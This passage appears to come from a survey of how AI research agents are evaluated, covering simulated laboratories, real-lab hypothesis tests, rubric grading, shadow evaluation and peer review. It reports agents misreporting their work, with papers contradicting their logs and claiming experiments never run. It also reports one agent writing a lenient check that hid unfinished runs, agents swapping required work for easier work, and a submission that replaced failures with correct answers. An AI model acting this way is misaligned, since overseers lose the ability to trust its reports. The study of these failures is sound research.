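| Whole tasks | An agent that learned particular solutions |
| Whole fields | Skills that do not carry over |
| The final judge | An agent that learned to please the judge used in training |

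A task's hidden tests are useful for checking a program, but they cannot fairly measure a model that was trained on their scores. In Scientist World, 8% of attempts in improve mode and 5% in innovate mode did better than the paper's method on the visible tests but worse on the hidden ones. Lu and colleagues used scores from the hidden tests as rewards when they trained their small model, so they needed to evaluate it on ten papers that appeared nowhere in its training.

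Goel and colleagues drew one of their test sets from papers published in August and September 2025, after the release of the models they studied, and had a panel of other leading models grade the plans. Using different graders guards against quirks of the original grader, but not against preferences that AI judges share.

Even a separate test set becomes less useful once it is public, because later models may have trained on it. Lu and colleagues plan to keep adding environments from new papers, and estimate that about 1,500 suitable papers appear each month. This would supply new tasks, but a developer would still have to check that each paper came out after the model's training data ended.

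## Slow, costly and physical experiments

Trial and error works best when feedback is fast. If an experiment takes five minutes, an agent can run 144 in 12 hours and design each one after seeing the last result. If each experiment is a two-week laboratory assay (a test that measures something in a biological or chemical sample), running 144 the same way would take five and a half years.

Suppose one change in 20 improves the result. An agent that tries changes at random will find about seven improvements in 144 trials. In 26 trials it will find one or two on average, with a 26% chance of finding none.

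A laboratory can test more samples per round by running many assays at once, but each round takes just as long. A standard plate holds 96 samples, so 26 rounds could test about 2,500 samples a year. The agent has to choose all 96 before it sees any results, then wait two weeks to follow up on whatever worked. Training an agent this way would take even longer. Si and colleagues needed 68 rounds of 128 ideas each to train a model on machine learning experiments. At two weeks per round, 68 rounds would take 2.6 years, even if the laboratory could test all 128 ideas at once.

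Physical measurements are also noisy. If the true difference between two treatments is as large as the typical error of one measurement (one standard deviation), the laboratory needs about eight measurements of each treatment, or 16 in total, before the difference is twice its standard error.

Even a precise result may answer only part of the question. A drug that reduces scarring in a dish of liver cells may be toxic to a patient. If a drug has no effect in the dish, the hypothesis may be wrong, or the cells may have been unhealthy. Astronomers often cannot repeat an observation, because an event such as a supernova can fade before the sky clears. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) describes the feedback in biomedicine as sparse, delayed and noisy.

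With so few experiments, the agent's choice of which to run matters much more. *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026) describes agents looking for the law that governs a simple system with three variables. If the early measurements miss a narrow peak, the smooth curves that best fit the data all agree across the gap, so the agent has no reason to look there. Claude Sonnet 5.5 recovered the true law in all ten trials in which it measured at least three positions across the relevant range. The paper recommends spreading early experiments widely and then concentrating on anything unexpected.

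An agent also has to know when to stop running experiments. *When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (2026) points out that existing systems give no verifiable warning when none of the explanations they are considering can be right. Continuing to test those explanations wastes an evening if each experiment is a five-minute simulation, but it could waste a year's budget in a laboratory.

### ScienceWorld and DiscoveryWorld

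Simulated laboratories avoid the delay. *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) simulates elementary-school science experiments in ten connected places, including a kitchen and a workshop. The agent explores them by typing short commands and reading descriptions of what happens.

In one task, the agent has to find out whether a metal fork conducts electricity. It finds the fork in the kitchen, carries it to the workshop and wires it into a circuit with a battery and a light bulb. If the bulb lights up, the agent puts the fork in a blue box, and if not, in a green one. It earns part of the score for each intermediate goal.

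An agent that knows metal conducts electricity could skip the circuit and go straight to the blue box. A paired task therefore replaces the fork with something like "unknown substance B", so the agent has to do the experiment.

In 2022 the best agent on ScienceWorld, a small program trained by reinforcement learning inside the simulation, scored only 17%, and agents built on language models scored 8% or less. Ai2's *Evaluating agents for scientific discovery* (April 2026) reports that the leading models of early 2025 scored in the low 80s. The ten best models in the current version of *TALES*, a collection of text games by Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), now score between 90% and 96% on ScienceWorld, which leaves little room for improvement. They are given only a short general instruction and at most 100 steps per task.

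*DISCOVERYWORLD* (Jansen, Côté and colleagues, 2024) is harder, because the agent has to work out what to investigate. Its 120 tasks are set on an imaginary planet and range from dating ancient objects to finding out why colonists fall ill. In one task, the agent has to start a reactor by tuning it to the resonance frequencies of several crystals. It knows the frequencies of some crystals but not of two others. It can measure five properties of each crystal, one of which determines the frequency.

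Suppose the property is density, and two known crystals have density readings of 2 and 5 and frequencies of 294 and 582. The slope is (582 − 294) ÷ (5 − 2) = 96, so the frequency is 96 × density + 102. A crystal with a reading of 4 should then resonate at 486. But a straight line fits any two points, so another property might seem to work just as well until the agent tries the predicted frequency on the reactor.

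DiscoveryWorld scores three things separately.

| Measure | What it checks in the reactor task |
|---|---|
| Completion | The agent solved the task |
| Process | The agent took useful steps, such as examining every crystal with the right instrument |
| Knowledge | The agent's notes state that frequency depends on density and give the correct equation |

The separate score for knowledge is useful because trying every frequency can start the reactor. Jansen and colleagues recruited 11 human scientists, some of whom used this kind of brute force when they got stuck. On average, the scientists completed 66% of the tasks at the two higher difficulty levels but scored only 55% for knowledge.

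The agents of 2024, which ran on GPT-4o, did much worse. The best one completed 38% of the easy tasks and 18% of the hardest. In April 2026, Ai2 reported that some of the best systems scored about 20% on the harder tasks, but those systems were already about a year old. Peter Jansen, who led the development of both simulations, doubted that newer agents would be much better. However, agents have since improved on ScienceWorld, and ARIA reported a large improvement over six months in its own simulated worlds. These gains suggest that the 20% figure probably understates what current agents can do.

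### What the simplified physics leaves out

ScienceWorld's simplifications remove much of the difficulty of experimental work. Heat flows according to a simplified formula, plants grow in sudden stages, and circuits have no resistance. A bulb is therefore either on or off, and the agent never has to decide whether a dim light means a poor conductor or a loose wire.

DiscoveryWorld also leaves out a lot. The agent has 14 basic actions and can teleport to any object it has already seen. The data are unusually clear: in the dating task, for example, one radioisotope follows the objects' ages and the others have almost no correlation with them. Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that success in the simulation may not carry over to the real world, where there are far more things to try. They reply that the agent still has to form hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results, as a scientist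 does. This is true, but it does not show that the results hold without the simplifications, as Hanks demanded of experimenters in 1993.

Some evidence suggests that skill in one text world carries over only partly to another. The ten models that scored at least 90% on ScienceWorld scored at most 23% on Jericho, a set of text adventures written for people. The gap is smaller than it looks, because even following a known step-by-step solution scores only 58% within the 100-step limit.

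Neither simulation reproduces the high cost of a physical trial. Running an agent on all 120 DiscoveryWorld tasks cost $3,000 to $10,000 in 2024, or about $25 to $80 per task, nearly all of it for the language model. The agent could repeat a failed experiment immediately at almost no extra cost.

### Simulations that charge for experiments

Some newer simulations do limit the number of experiments. *Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives an agent a budget and a price list. In one of its 80 simulated systems, two populations share an environment, and the agent can pay to change the supply of nutrients, add individuals to one population or hold that population constant. The measurements are noisy, and the system depends on two resources that the agent cannot measure directly in an ordinary run. The agent has to write equations for the system, and a separate program then estimates the numbers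 in them.

The score depends on how well the equations predict new experiments, including some that run much longer or use conditions outside the normal range. For most systems, the agent passes if its error is below a tenth of the system's variation. GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of the 80 systems, Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, and the other seven models solved between 17 and 24.

In 55% of the failures, the agent had bought enough data. When Ji and colleagues supplied the correct form of the equations and fitted it to the agent's measurements, the fitted equations passed the hidden tests. They conclude that the main difficulty is finding the structure of the system, not getting the data. This seems largely right, but data that are enough to fit the correct equations may not be enough to distinguish them from wrong ones. In some of these failures, the agent might have needed better experiments to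 discover its mistake.

Agents also tended to revise their equations to fit the data they already had. In one case, a DeepSeek model reduced its error on past experiments by 76%, but its new equations failed completely on a test with larger starting populations. Someone with a fast simulator could discover such a failure at once, but someone running laboratory experiments might need several more weeks.

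In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), agents look for unfamiliar laws of motion in simulated worlds. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better when they chose their own experiments than when the experiments were random. Both passed about half of the worlds.

ARIA tested how efficiently agents use experiments by having them design an alloy from 40 ingredients. Each experiment gave noisy measurements, and every experiment after the first 15 lowered the score. When the agents could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 found better materials on average than GPT-5.4 but ran about 159 experiments, compared with GPT-5.4's 35. If each took two weeks and the experiments ran one after another, Gemini 3.1 would need about six years and GPT-5.4 about 16 months. The better strategy therefore depends on how much time and money each experiment takes. A testbed that didn't penalise extra experiments would favour Gemini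 3.1, even though its approach would take a laboratory longer and cost more.

### Hypotheses tested in real laboratories

Tests in real laboratories are much rarer, and most reports describe only a few hypotheses. *Conjecture Machines* (2026), a Google DeepMind essay based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, gives one example. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that could treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. Peltz chose two candidates based on the literature and long experience, and Co-Scientist, Google DeepMind's agent for generating hypotheses, chose three.

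In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped. The agent, Co-Scientist, proposed three drugs, and two of them blocked the scarring and encouraged the cells to regenerate. A person had already chosen the disease and the kind of treatment to look for.

This is a real success, but it is weak evidence that the agent chooses better than an expert. If two of the five drugs work, a random choice of three would include both 30% of the time. Google DeepMind also chose which result to present. And a result in liver cells does not show that either drug would help a patient.

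In another case, the experiments came before the AI's hypothesis. José Penadés and colleagues at Imperial College London had spent most of a decade working out how a family of bacteria spreads resistance to antibiotics, but had not published the answer. In 2024 Penadés described the problem to Co-Scientist. Within two days it proposed five explanations, and its top-ranked explanation matched the team's finding that genetic material moves between species by acquiring tails from viruses.

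Using a finished experiment avoids the wait, and the agent could not have looked up the result because it was unpublished. But the team had already chosen a question with an interesting answer, and its description of the problem may have narrowed the possibilities. The case also does not show how the agent would have responded if the first experiment had failed.

*Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) tests whether agents can learn from experiments, which a single list of successful drugs cannot show. Agents guided several rounds of laboratory work on aptamers, short strands of DNA that bind to a chosen molecule. A useful aptamer should bind to its target and little else. When tests against several targets showed that the strands were binding too widely, the agents traced the problem to certain sequence patterns and switched to other families of structures.

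Such cases are still uncommon. Ding and colleagues found only nine systems that complete the whole cycle from hypothesis to result and back. Only one of these, a 2020 system for optimising materials called CAMEO, had been externally validated by physical experiments, and it does not use a language model. Their survey concentrates on computational research, so it probably misses some laboratory systems. However, Fang and colleagues also describe the evidence for the full cycle in biomedicine as often anecdotal.

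### Is testing becoming the bottleneck?

If agents make hypotheses easier to produce while experiments stay slow, untested hypotheses should accumulate. People interviewed for a Google DeepMind essay say this is already happening in most sciences. They have first-hand experience, but they work for a company that develops such agents, and the essay does not measure the effect.

Better evidence comes from a survey that asked 637 scientists in the United States and Britain how AI had affected their work (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026, *AI in Science*). About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to a later stage of research, such as physical experiments or data collection.

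The survey supports the idea of a shift, but it does not show that the problem affects all of science, since most of the scientists did not report a larger backlog. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) that the researchers recruited participants through online panels, so frequent users of AI may be overrepresented. A growing backlog is also ambiguous, because some scientists may have more good ideas than they can test while others may have a long list of poor ones.

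Checking AI output also takes time, even before lab work begins. The scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average. Of those who saved time, 89% spent more than a tenth of it checking the output, and 46% spent more than a quarter, which is more than an hour and three-quarters for someone who saves seven hours.

Faster reasoning may do little to shorten a project. Suppose a project involves ten weeks of reading, planning and analysis, followed by ten four-week experiments run one after another. If an agent cuts the desk work from ten weeks to one, the whole project takes 41 weeks instead of 50, a saving of 18%.

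But the agent could save much more time by choosing better experiments. If one hypothesis in ten is correct, a laboratory that tests them one at a time needs ten tests on average to find a correct one. If one in four of the agent's choices is correct, the average falls to four tests, and the laboratory work takes 16 weeks instead of 40. The agent's reasoning can therefore ease the bottleneck if it produces better hypotheses, or create it if it only produces more of them. The survey does not distinguish between these effects.

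Physical experiments will limit some fields more than others. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) assumes that AI becomes better and cheaper than people at nearly every scientific task done on a computer. It argues that choosing what to test and getting physical evidence would then constrain research more, but that research in mathematics and parts of computer science could be done entirely on computers. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) likewise expects formal and theoretical subjects to speed up first.

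### Automated laboratories

An automated laboratory uses robots to carry out experiments, often directed by software that also plans the experiments. It can work through the night and handle far more samples than a person can, but it cannot make cells grow faster or a chemical reaction finish sooner.

Suppose a two-week assay takes two days of handling and 12 days of cell growth. Robots that cut the handling time to almost nothing would raise the number of rounds from 26 to 30 a year. If they also handled ten plates at a time instead of one, the number of samples a year would rise from about 2,500 to nearly 29,000. In this example, automation helps an agent that can plan large batches but does little for one that changes one thing at a time and waits for each result.

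Large batches also bring back the problem of samples that score well by chance, so the agent would have to retest its leading samples, which would use another of its 30 rounds.

Automated laboratories also suit only some kinds of work. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that they are mostly limited to certain chemistry experiments and that animal work is much harder to automate. The laboratories are expensive and, according to Google DeepMind, which is investing in them, early in development. The company recommends that governments build shared facilities, and the US National Science Foundation has committed $100 million to a network of them.

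*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* describes automated laboratories and contract research companies as services that software can call. An agent could order an experiment much as it now runs a program, and a laboratory would not need its own robots. More agents could use the equipment, but they would still compete for the same machines unless somebody built more.

Research on patients is the hardest to speed up. The same paper suggests that AI could search health records to find suitable participants for clinical trials, which would shorten recruitment. But if a trial has to follow patients for five years to see whether a drug prevents liver failure, faster recruitment will not shorten the follow-up.

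## Grading research that has no reference answer

When an agent plans its own experiments and writes a paper on an unanswered question, graders have no reference answer and often no metric for judging its quality. Testers have tried three other ways to grade such work.

| Method | Who chooses the question | Who grades the paper | What they compare it with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions set in advance | A scientist | An AI model that can read the code and logs | A rubric that the scientist has approved |
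| Shadow evaluation | The authors of an unpublished paper | The same authors | What they learned by working on the question |
| Peer review | The agent or its developers | Reviewers for a conference or journal | The usual standard for acceptance |

### Fifteen directions from working scientists

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) recruited ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US national laboratories. Each scientist proposed at least one follow-up to their own work that, as far as they knew, was unpublished and would deserve publication if done well. The 15 proposed directions are in fields including quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. About half have no metric to improve. One of these is to find how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate before its output fails, and the agent has to decide which experiments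 would settle the question.

The scientists also described what a successful paper would have to achieve. Claude Opus 5 expanded their notes into a task description and two rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. One task is to find a better strategy for choosing where to take the next measurement. An early version required improvement on a "vast majority" of five test functions. The final version defines the best outcome as a large speedup on at least four of the five, where a large speedup means matching the existing strategies' final accuracy with at most half the measurements.

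The agent receives the original paper, its code and data, and the task description, which states all the conditions. It has internet access and no time limit. If it stops early, the testers' software restarts it and tells it to check its work, for up to five rounds. The agent submits a paper with its code and logs, which must pass three tests:

- Integrity: the paper describes what the agent really did, and its numbers match the logs.
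- Completeness: the submission contains every required part.
- Sufficiency: the work meets the scientist's conditions for success.

A submission is valid only if it passes every item in all three tests. The judge, GPT-6 Astra, graded each submission four times, and an item counted as passed only if it passed in at least three of the four gradings.

Nine agents attempted all 15 tasks, and none of the 135 submissions was valid. Integrity alone ruled out 114 of them.

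| Agent | Integrity items passed | Direction items passed | Papers that passed the integrity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 84% | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90% | 80% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89% | 75% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 67% | 71% | 0 of 15 |
| The other five | 54% to 65% | 44% to 67% | 0 of 75 |

The direction items cover completeness and sufficiency. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert solution on most of REE's fixed-metric problems but produced no valid papers.

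The most common integrity failures were papers that did not match their code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the records (85) and claims of work the agent had not done (68). Only one submission, by GPT-6 Astra, was complete. Most of the others lacked required files or records, such as a timestamped plan written before the final experiments. Agents also missed the scientific targets in 83 submissions.

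Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs to find out why. In 58 of them, the agent was too lenient when checking its own work. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two settings, but the program that launched its experiments included only one setting. The agent then wrote a completeness check that used that program's list instead of the original plan. The check reported that all 41 runs had finished, although four planned experiments had never started.

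In 34 runs, the agent recognised that it had not met a requirement and carried on anyway, and in 21 it replaced the required work with something easier. When Lee and colleagues compared papers by the same agent, those that took longer were no better.

### One failed item sinks a paper

As in ReplicationBench, requiring every part to be right magnifies the effect of a small error rate. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,376 verdicts in total, which implies that its integrity rubric has about 18 items per paper. An agent that independently passed each item 98% of the time would pass all 18 on about 70% of papers (0.98¹⁸), close to GPT-6 Astra's 73%. At 90% per item, it would pass all 18 on only 15% of papers. Claude Opus 5.5 did somewhat better, at 27%, probably because its failures were concentrated in fewer papers.

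If a paper needed only 90% of the items in a test to pass it, GPT-6 Astra would have passed integrity on 13 of its 15 papers, completeness on eight and sufficiency on four. The six weakest agents would still have failed integrity every time. The strict rule therefore explains some of the best agents' failures but not the weakest agents' results.

A strict rule makes sense for the integrity test, because one false claim about an experiment can invalidate a paper's conclusion. It is harder to defend for the other two tests. Lee and colleagues call the items necessary conditions, but Claude wrote many of the details from a direction of two or three sentences. A scientist who approved a long list might not reject a colleague's paper for missing one item, especially one about record-keeping.

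Nobody knows how many human papers would pass, because no humans attempted the tasks and the original papers were not graded with similar rubrics. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite an automated check of roughly 250,000 p-values in psychology that found at least one inconsistency in about half of the papers. That check was much narrower, but it suggests that many published papers would also fail an all-or-nothing test. The result is good evidence that agents cannot yet carry out these directions reliably, but it does not measure how far they lag behind scientists.

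### The judge was also a contestant

GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers and ranked first. To test for favouritism, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions. Claude also ranked OpenAI's agents above Anthropic's, so the order probably does not come from judges favouring their own company's models. However, Claude passed twice as many submissions on integrity as GPT-6 Astra did. At that rate, about 42 of all 135 submissions would pass and 93 would fail. Most would still fail, but the exact number depends on the judge.

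Claude Opus 5.5 was also a less consistent judge than GPT-6 Astra. Lee and colleagues had both models grade 52 submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave 87% of the submissions the same overall grade every time, compared with 58% for Claude Opus 5.5.

Lee and colleagues also asked the scientists to read three anonymous papers written by Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for each task. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' criticisms that a paper failed to meet the chosen direction. On average, it agreed with 80% of the major weaknesses that the rubrics covered, and with 69% of the covered criticisms about scientific quality and impact. These figures provide little evidence about whether the judge is too harsh, because a judge that failed everything would agree with every criticism.

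The disagreements show what is hard to put into a rubric. One scientist complained that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work led to the new method. The judge had found the paper's discussion of the literature substantial because it compared the new method with several others. Lee and colleagues conclude that the rubrics can check necessary conditions, but judging scientific merit still takes an expert.

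"Integrity" may also be a misleading name for what many of the papers got wrong. Lee and colleagues describe the 114 failing submissions as "not honest". But when Alfaqeeh and colleagues had people trace 256 numbers from 18 submissions, about four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. For instance, a paper might report a standard deviation as an average. This misleads readers as badly as an invented number, but it looks more like carelessness than fraud.

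Misattribution is also harder to detect. A program that only searched the agent's files for each reported number would accept 87% to 95% of the misattributed ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that also compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels in the files. People agreed with the program on 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all numbers, and most of the rest were correct, so a failure to certify is not evidence of misconduct.

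### Shadow evaluation

A rubric can only cover what its makers thought of beforehand. In a shadow evaluation, people who know the question well instead judge the agent's finished paper as a whole. Kirgis and colleagues introduced the method with two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. They gave each paper's central question to an agent and asked the original authors to review the agent's work as they would any other submission.

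One question was whether an AI model's personality can be separated into traits and controlled by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The other was how to build an alarm that warns when a model that makes predictions from tables has become less accurate because its new data differ from the old. The alarm had to ignore differences that don't reduce accuracy.

The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, $3,000 in model credits and a separate budget for graphics processors. The human authors scored the personality paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the alarm paper 1 out of 6 ("Strong Reject").

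The agent did all the engineering unaided. It reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, and ran hundreds of experiments. Humans only fixed a bug in the scaffold, extended the deadline by a day, and asked for clearer writing. Kirgis and colleagues had asked collaborators for predictions beforehand, and nine of 11 expected the agent to get stuck on errors it could not resolve.

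The authors also thought that the agent's first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas. The problems came after those hypotheses failed. On the alarm question, the agent tried several signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this "a kind of 'proof by example' fallacy".

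Kirgis and colleagues identified five kinds of failure in the logs.

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Poor judgement of what is publishable | The agents relied on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets |
| Uncreative responses to problems | They answered criticism by adding caveats instead of designing a stronger test |
| Too little backtracking | One agent rejected six approaches in 14 hours, then kept the same direction for the rest of the project |
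| Poor awareness of resources | Both agents left more than half of their model credits unspent |
| Forgotten instructions | Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit |

Better feedback would probably not have been enough. The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human authors. Its reviews listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents mostly fixed the minor ones. The reviewer may not have been a good judge of quality, though. It saw only papers that deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

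### What two papers can establish

Two rejections are very little evidence about how often an agent would succeed. The twelve collaborators who made predictions gave a median chance of 30% that a paper would get at least a weak acceptance. If that figure were right and the two results were independent, both papers would fail 49% of the time. ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, accepts roughly 32% of submissions. At that rate, a typical pair of papers by human researchers has a 46% chance of two rejections.

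The reviews are stronger evidence than the count. Neither paper came close to passing, and the reviewers objected to basic choices of data and logic.

The graders may have been biased against the agent's approach, because they had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. One of the alarm paper's human authors also belonged to the core team that ran the study, and some members of that team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. Kirgis and colleagues disclose all this and have published the reviews. Outsiders can check the agent's work on the personality question but not yet on the alarm question, because the human paper on that question is unpublished.

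The design may have encouraged some of the failures. The agents had to produce a paper and could not report that they had found nothing worth publishing, which may have pushed them towards a negative result. They also had only six days, while the human authors spent months. But the agents stopped with time and money left, so a longer deadline alone would probably not have prevented the failures.

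Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, its own company's scaffold, to check whether the model or scaffold was to blame. This agent used real data with a natural shift, a clear improvement, but its experiments were still too small and it contributed nothing new. Its resource problem was the reverse of the earlier one. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, which left little for testing the best one properly.

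Repeating one of the two questions once cannot rule out that a better model would succeed. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models. *Into the Unknown* already provides some of the missing evidence, since its agents included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. That study was run by a different team, with different sciences and graders, and its agents also tended to notice a failure and write it up instead of trying another approach. The problem is therefore unlikely to be limited to two questions or one scaffold.

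### Peer review as a test

Conferences and journals already judge research without a reference answer, so some developers have submitted their agents' papers for review. In 2025, three papers written by AI Scientist v2 were submitted to a workshop at ICLR, where the reviewers did not know who wrote each paper. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and its developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. The company Intology reported that its system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. People helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

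An acceptance means little unless the developer also reports the rejections. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) generated agent papers for about $9 each in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 of them, for about $180, has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance. The developer can then announce that acceptance without mentioning the rejections.

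Even for human papers, acceptance depends a lot on luck. NeurIPS tested this in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The second figure is higher because it counts only accepted papers. If each committee accepts 25 papers out of 100 and they disagree on 24, then each has accepted 12 that the other rejected, which is almost half of its 25.

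*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026), a case study that does report its failures, describes four attempts to have agents write a machine learning paper. Three failed while the agents were carrying out or evaluating the experiments. The fourth produced a paper that was accepted at Agents4Science, a conference held online in October 2025. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) calls it the first conference at which AI agents were both the main authors and the reviewers. The conference accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, or 19%.

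The successful paper tested a way to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. The method checks whether a model's answers differ in meaning, and the agents found that it fails because a well-trained model may give nearly the same answer every time. Two AI reviewers and one human gave the paper 4 out of 6, a borderline acceptance, and a third AI reviewer gave it 6. The paper also passed the organisers' code audit.

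A reader who saw only the acceptance would not learn about the three failures or how much selection came before them. The system generated up to 15 ideas in each of three fields, and Trehan and Chopra chose four after getting advice from researchers who had written related papers. People also stopped most of the failing experiments and toned down exaggerated claims in the text.

The failed attempts are more informative about the agents than the accepted paper is. One was meant to combine two methods so that an agent could plan ahead inside a learned model of its environment. Training was slow and reached a time limit after only 1% of its steps. The coding agent then switched to a simpler, standard method, which removed the idea the experiment was supposed to test. Trehan and Chopra call this "implementation drift" and found it in all three failures. They used models from 2025, but *Into the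 Unknown* found newer agents cutting back the required work in a similar way.

### When reviewers also see the code

Zhang and colleagues tested how much a paper's score changes when reviewers can see the code and logs. They built ResearchArena, a simple scaffold that takes an agent from a broad topic to a finished paper. Three agents each wrote three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, for a total of 117 papers.

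The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an AI tool, scored the papers from the text alone, on ICLR's scale from 0 to 10. Claude Code's papers, written with Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 5.45, compared with the 5.42 that the tool would give the average human submission to ICLR. The three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code and logs. Finally, pairs of researchers inspected every paper and its files.

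| Agent | Score from the text alone | Score with code and logs | Results or settings that did not match the files | Invented or faulty references | Experiments too limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% | 26% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% | 41% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% | 82% |

The last three columns give the share of each agent's papers with the problem. Zhang and colleagues judged none of the 117 papers good enough for a top conference.

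Claude Code led Codex by half a point when reviewers saw only the text, but the lead almost disappeared once they could see the files. Codex rarely misreported its work, partly because it often presented its papers as small pilot studies. This kept the claims accurate but left many papers with too little evidence to be worth publishing. Giving Codex eight much faster processors did not raise its scores, so limited computing power was not the only reason its experiments were small.

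The two kinds of review used different AI models with different instructions, as well as different access to the code, so some of the drop in scores may come from harsher reviewers. Zhang and colleagues also did not have any human papers reviewed with their code and logs. Those might lose points too, so the drop does not show how much worse the agents' papers are than human ones. The mismatches that people found in the files are better evidence, because they do not depend on a reviewer's scale. All three agents are now outdated, so the rates probably overstate the problem in current models.

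The text-only tool was also poor at distinguishing good human papers from bad ones. Human reviewers scored ICLR's accepted papers 1.52 points higher than its rejected ones, but the tool's scores differed by only 0.25. Because the tool scores good and bad papers similarly, an average close to that of human papers is weak evidence of quality. In the shadow evaluation, the tool recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the experts later rejected, and the agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

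Both kinds of AI review also gave credit for admitting negative results, which Zhang and colleagues say human reviewers would not count as a strength. An agent that abandons each failed idea and reports the failure carefully can therefore earn credit in an AI review without finding anything useful.

### 936 agents reviewing one another

The largest test of AI reviewers comes from *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint from November 2026 by Samuel Schmidgall, Rehaan Ahmad and 41 co-authors. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents at 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and shared their code and data, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 036*. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. The agents reviewed one another's work, and agents at one laboratory founded a journal.

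Maier (2026) reports in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* that the journal's 1,408 reviews cost $52.65, or less than four cents each, but reviews written without the code were not very useful. The journal's editor, also an agent, wrote that referees who read only the text "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". These referees found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which stated the limitation openly. If half of all papers had a hidden flaw, only 11 in 21 of the papers that drew this objection would have one, which is little better than guessing.

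Running the code worked much better. A guest editor turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms that referees had called major, 77 (49%) overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones (20%). The criticisms were therefore useful suggestions for what to test, but the referees could badly misjudge how serious a problem was.

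On another occasion, the journal's editor read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious fault in each within 15 minutes. In one, the program replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Another agent saw the editor's warning, checked its own submission and found that test answers had leaked into it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, which was no longer statistically significant, and the agent withdrew the paper.

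*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that human conferences work in a similar way. The conference's own AI system would run the submitted code, match each claim to the evidence and write the account that reviewers read. Authors could correct a misunderstanding by changing the code or the list of claims, but they could not polish the text. People would still make the final decision. This would probably catch many of the mismatches in ResearchArena and *Into the Unknown*, but it would work only for research that runs on a computer.

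It would not catch a wrong interpretation of correct numbers, which was the agents' biggest weakness in the study of 936 agents. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that no effect existed. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so the conclusion does not follow even if every number is right. Nguyen had objected to much the same inference in the paper on the alarm.

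### Do agents have fewer new ideas?

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reports that the 936 agents did more rigorous research than people but introduced far fewer new concepts. The evidence for both claims is mixed.

One comparison matched 202 of the agents' papers with human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models rated the papers on a 10-point scale with authorship hidden. The agents' papers scored 2.0 points higher for rigour, and the human papers scored 0.4 points higher for novelty. But the raters read only the text, and the same study found text-only judges unreliable. All 21 judge configurations it tested failed a simple check with scrambled words. The agents' overall advantage also came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured procedure for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories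 did not differ significantly from the human ones overall.

A second comparison found a much larger difference in novelty. It covered continual learning, the study of how a model can learn new things without forgetting old ones.

| | 125 agent studies | 166 human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem | 20% | 90% |
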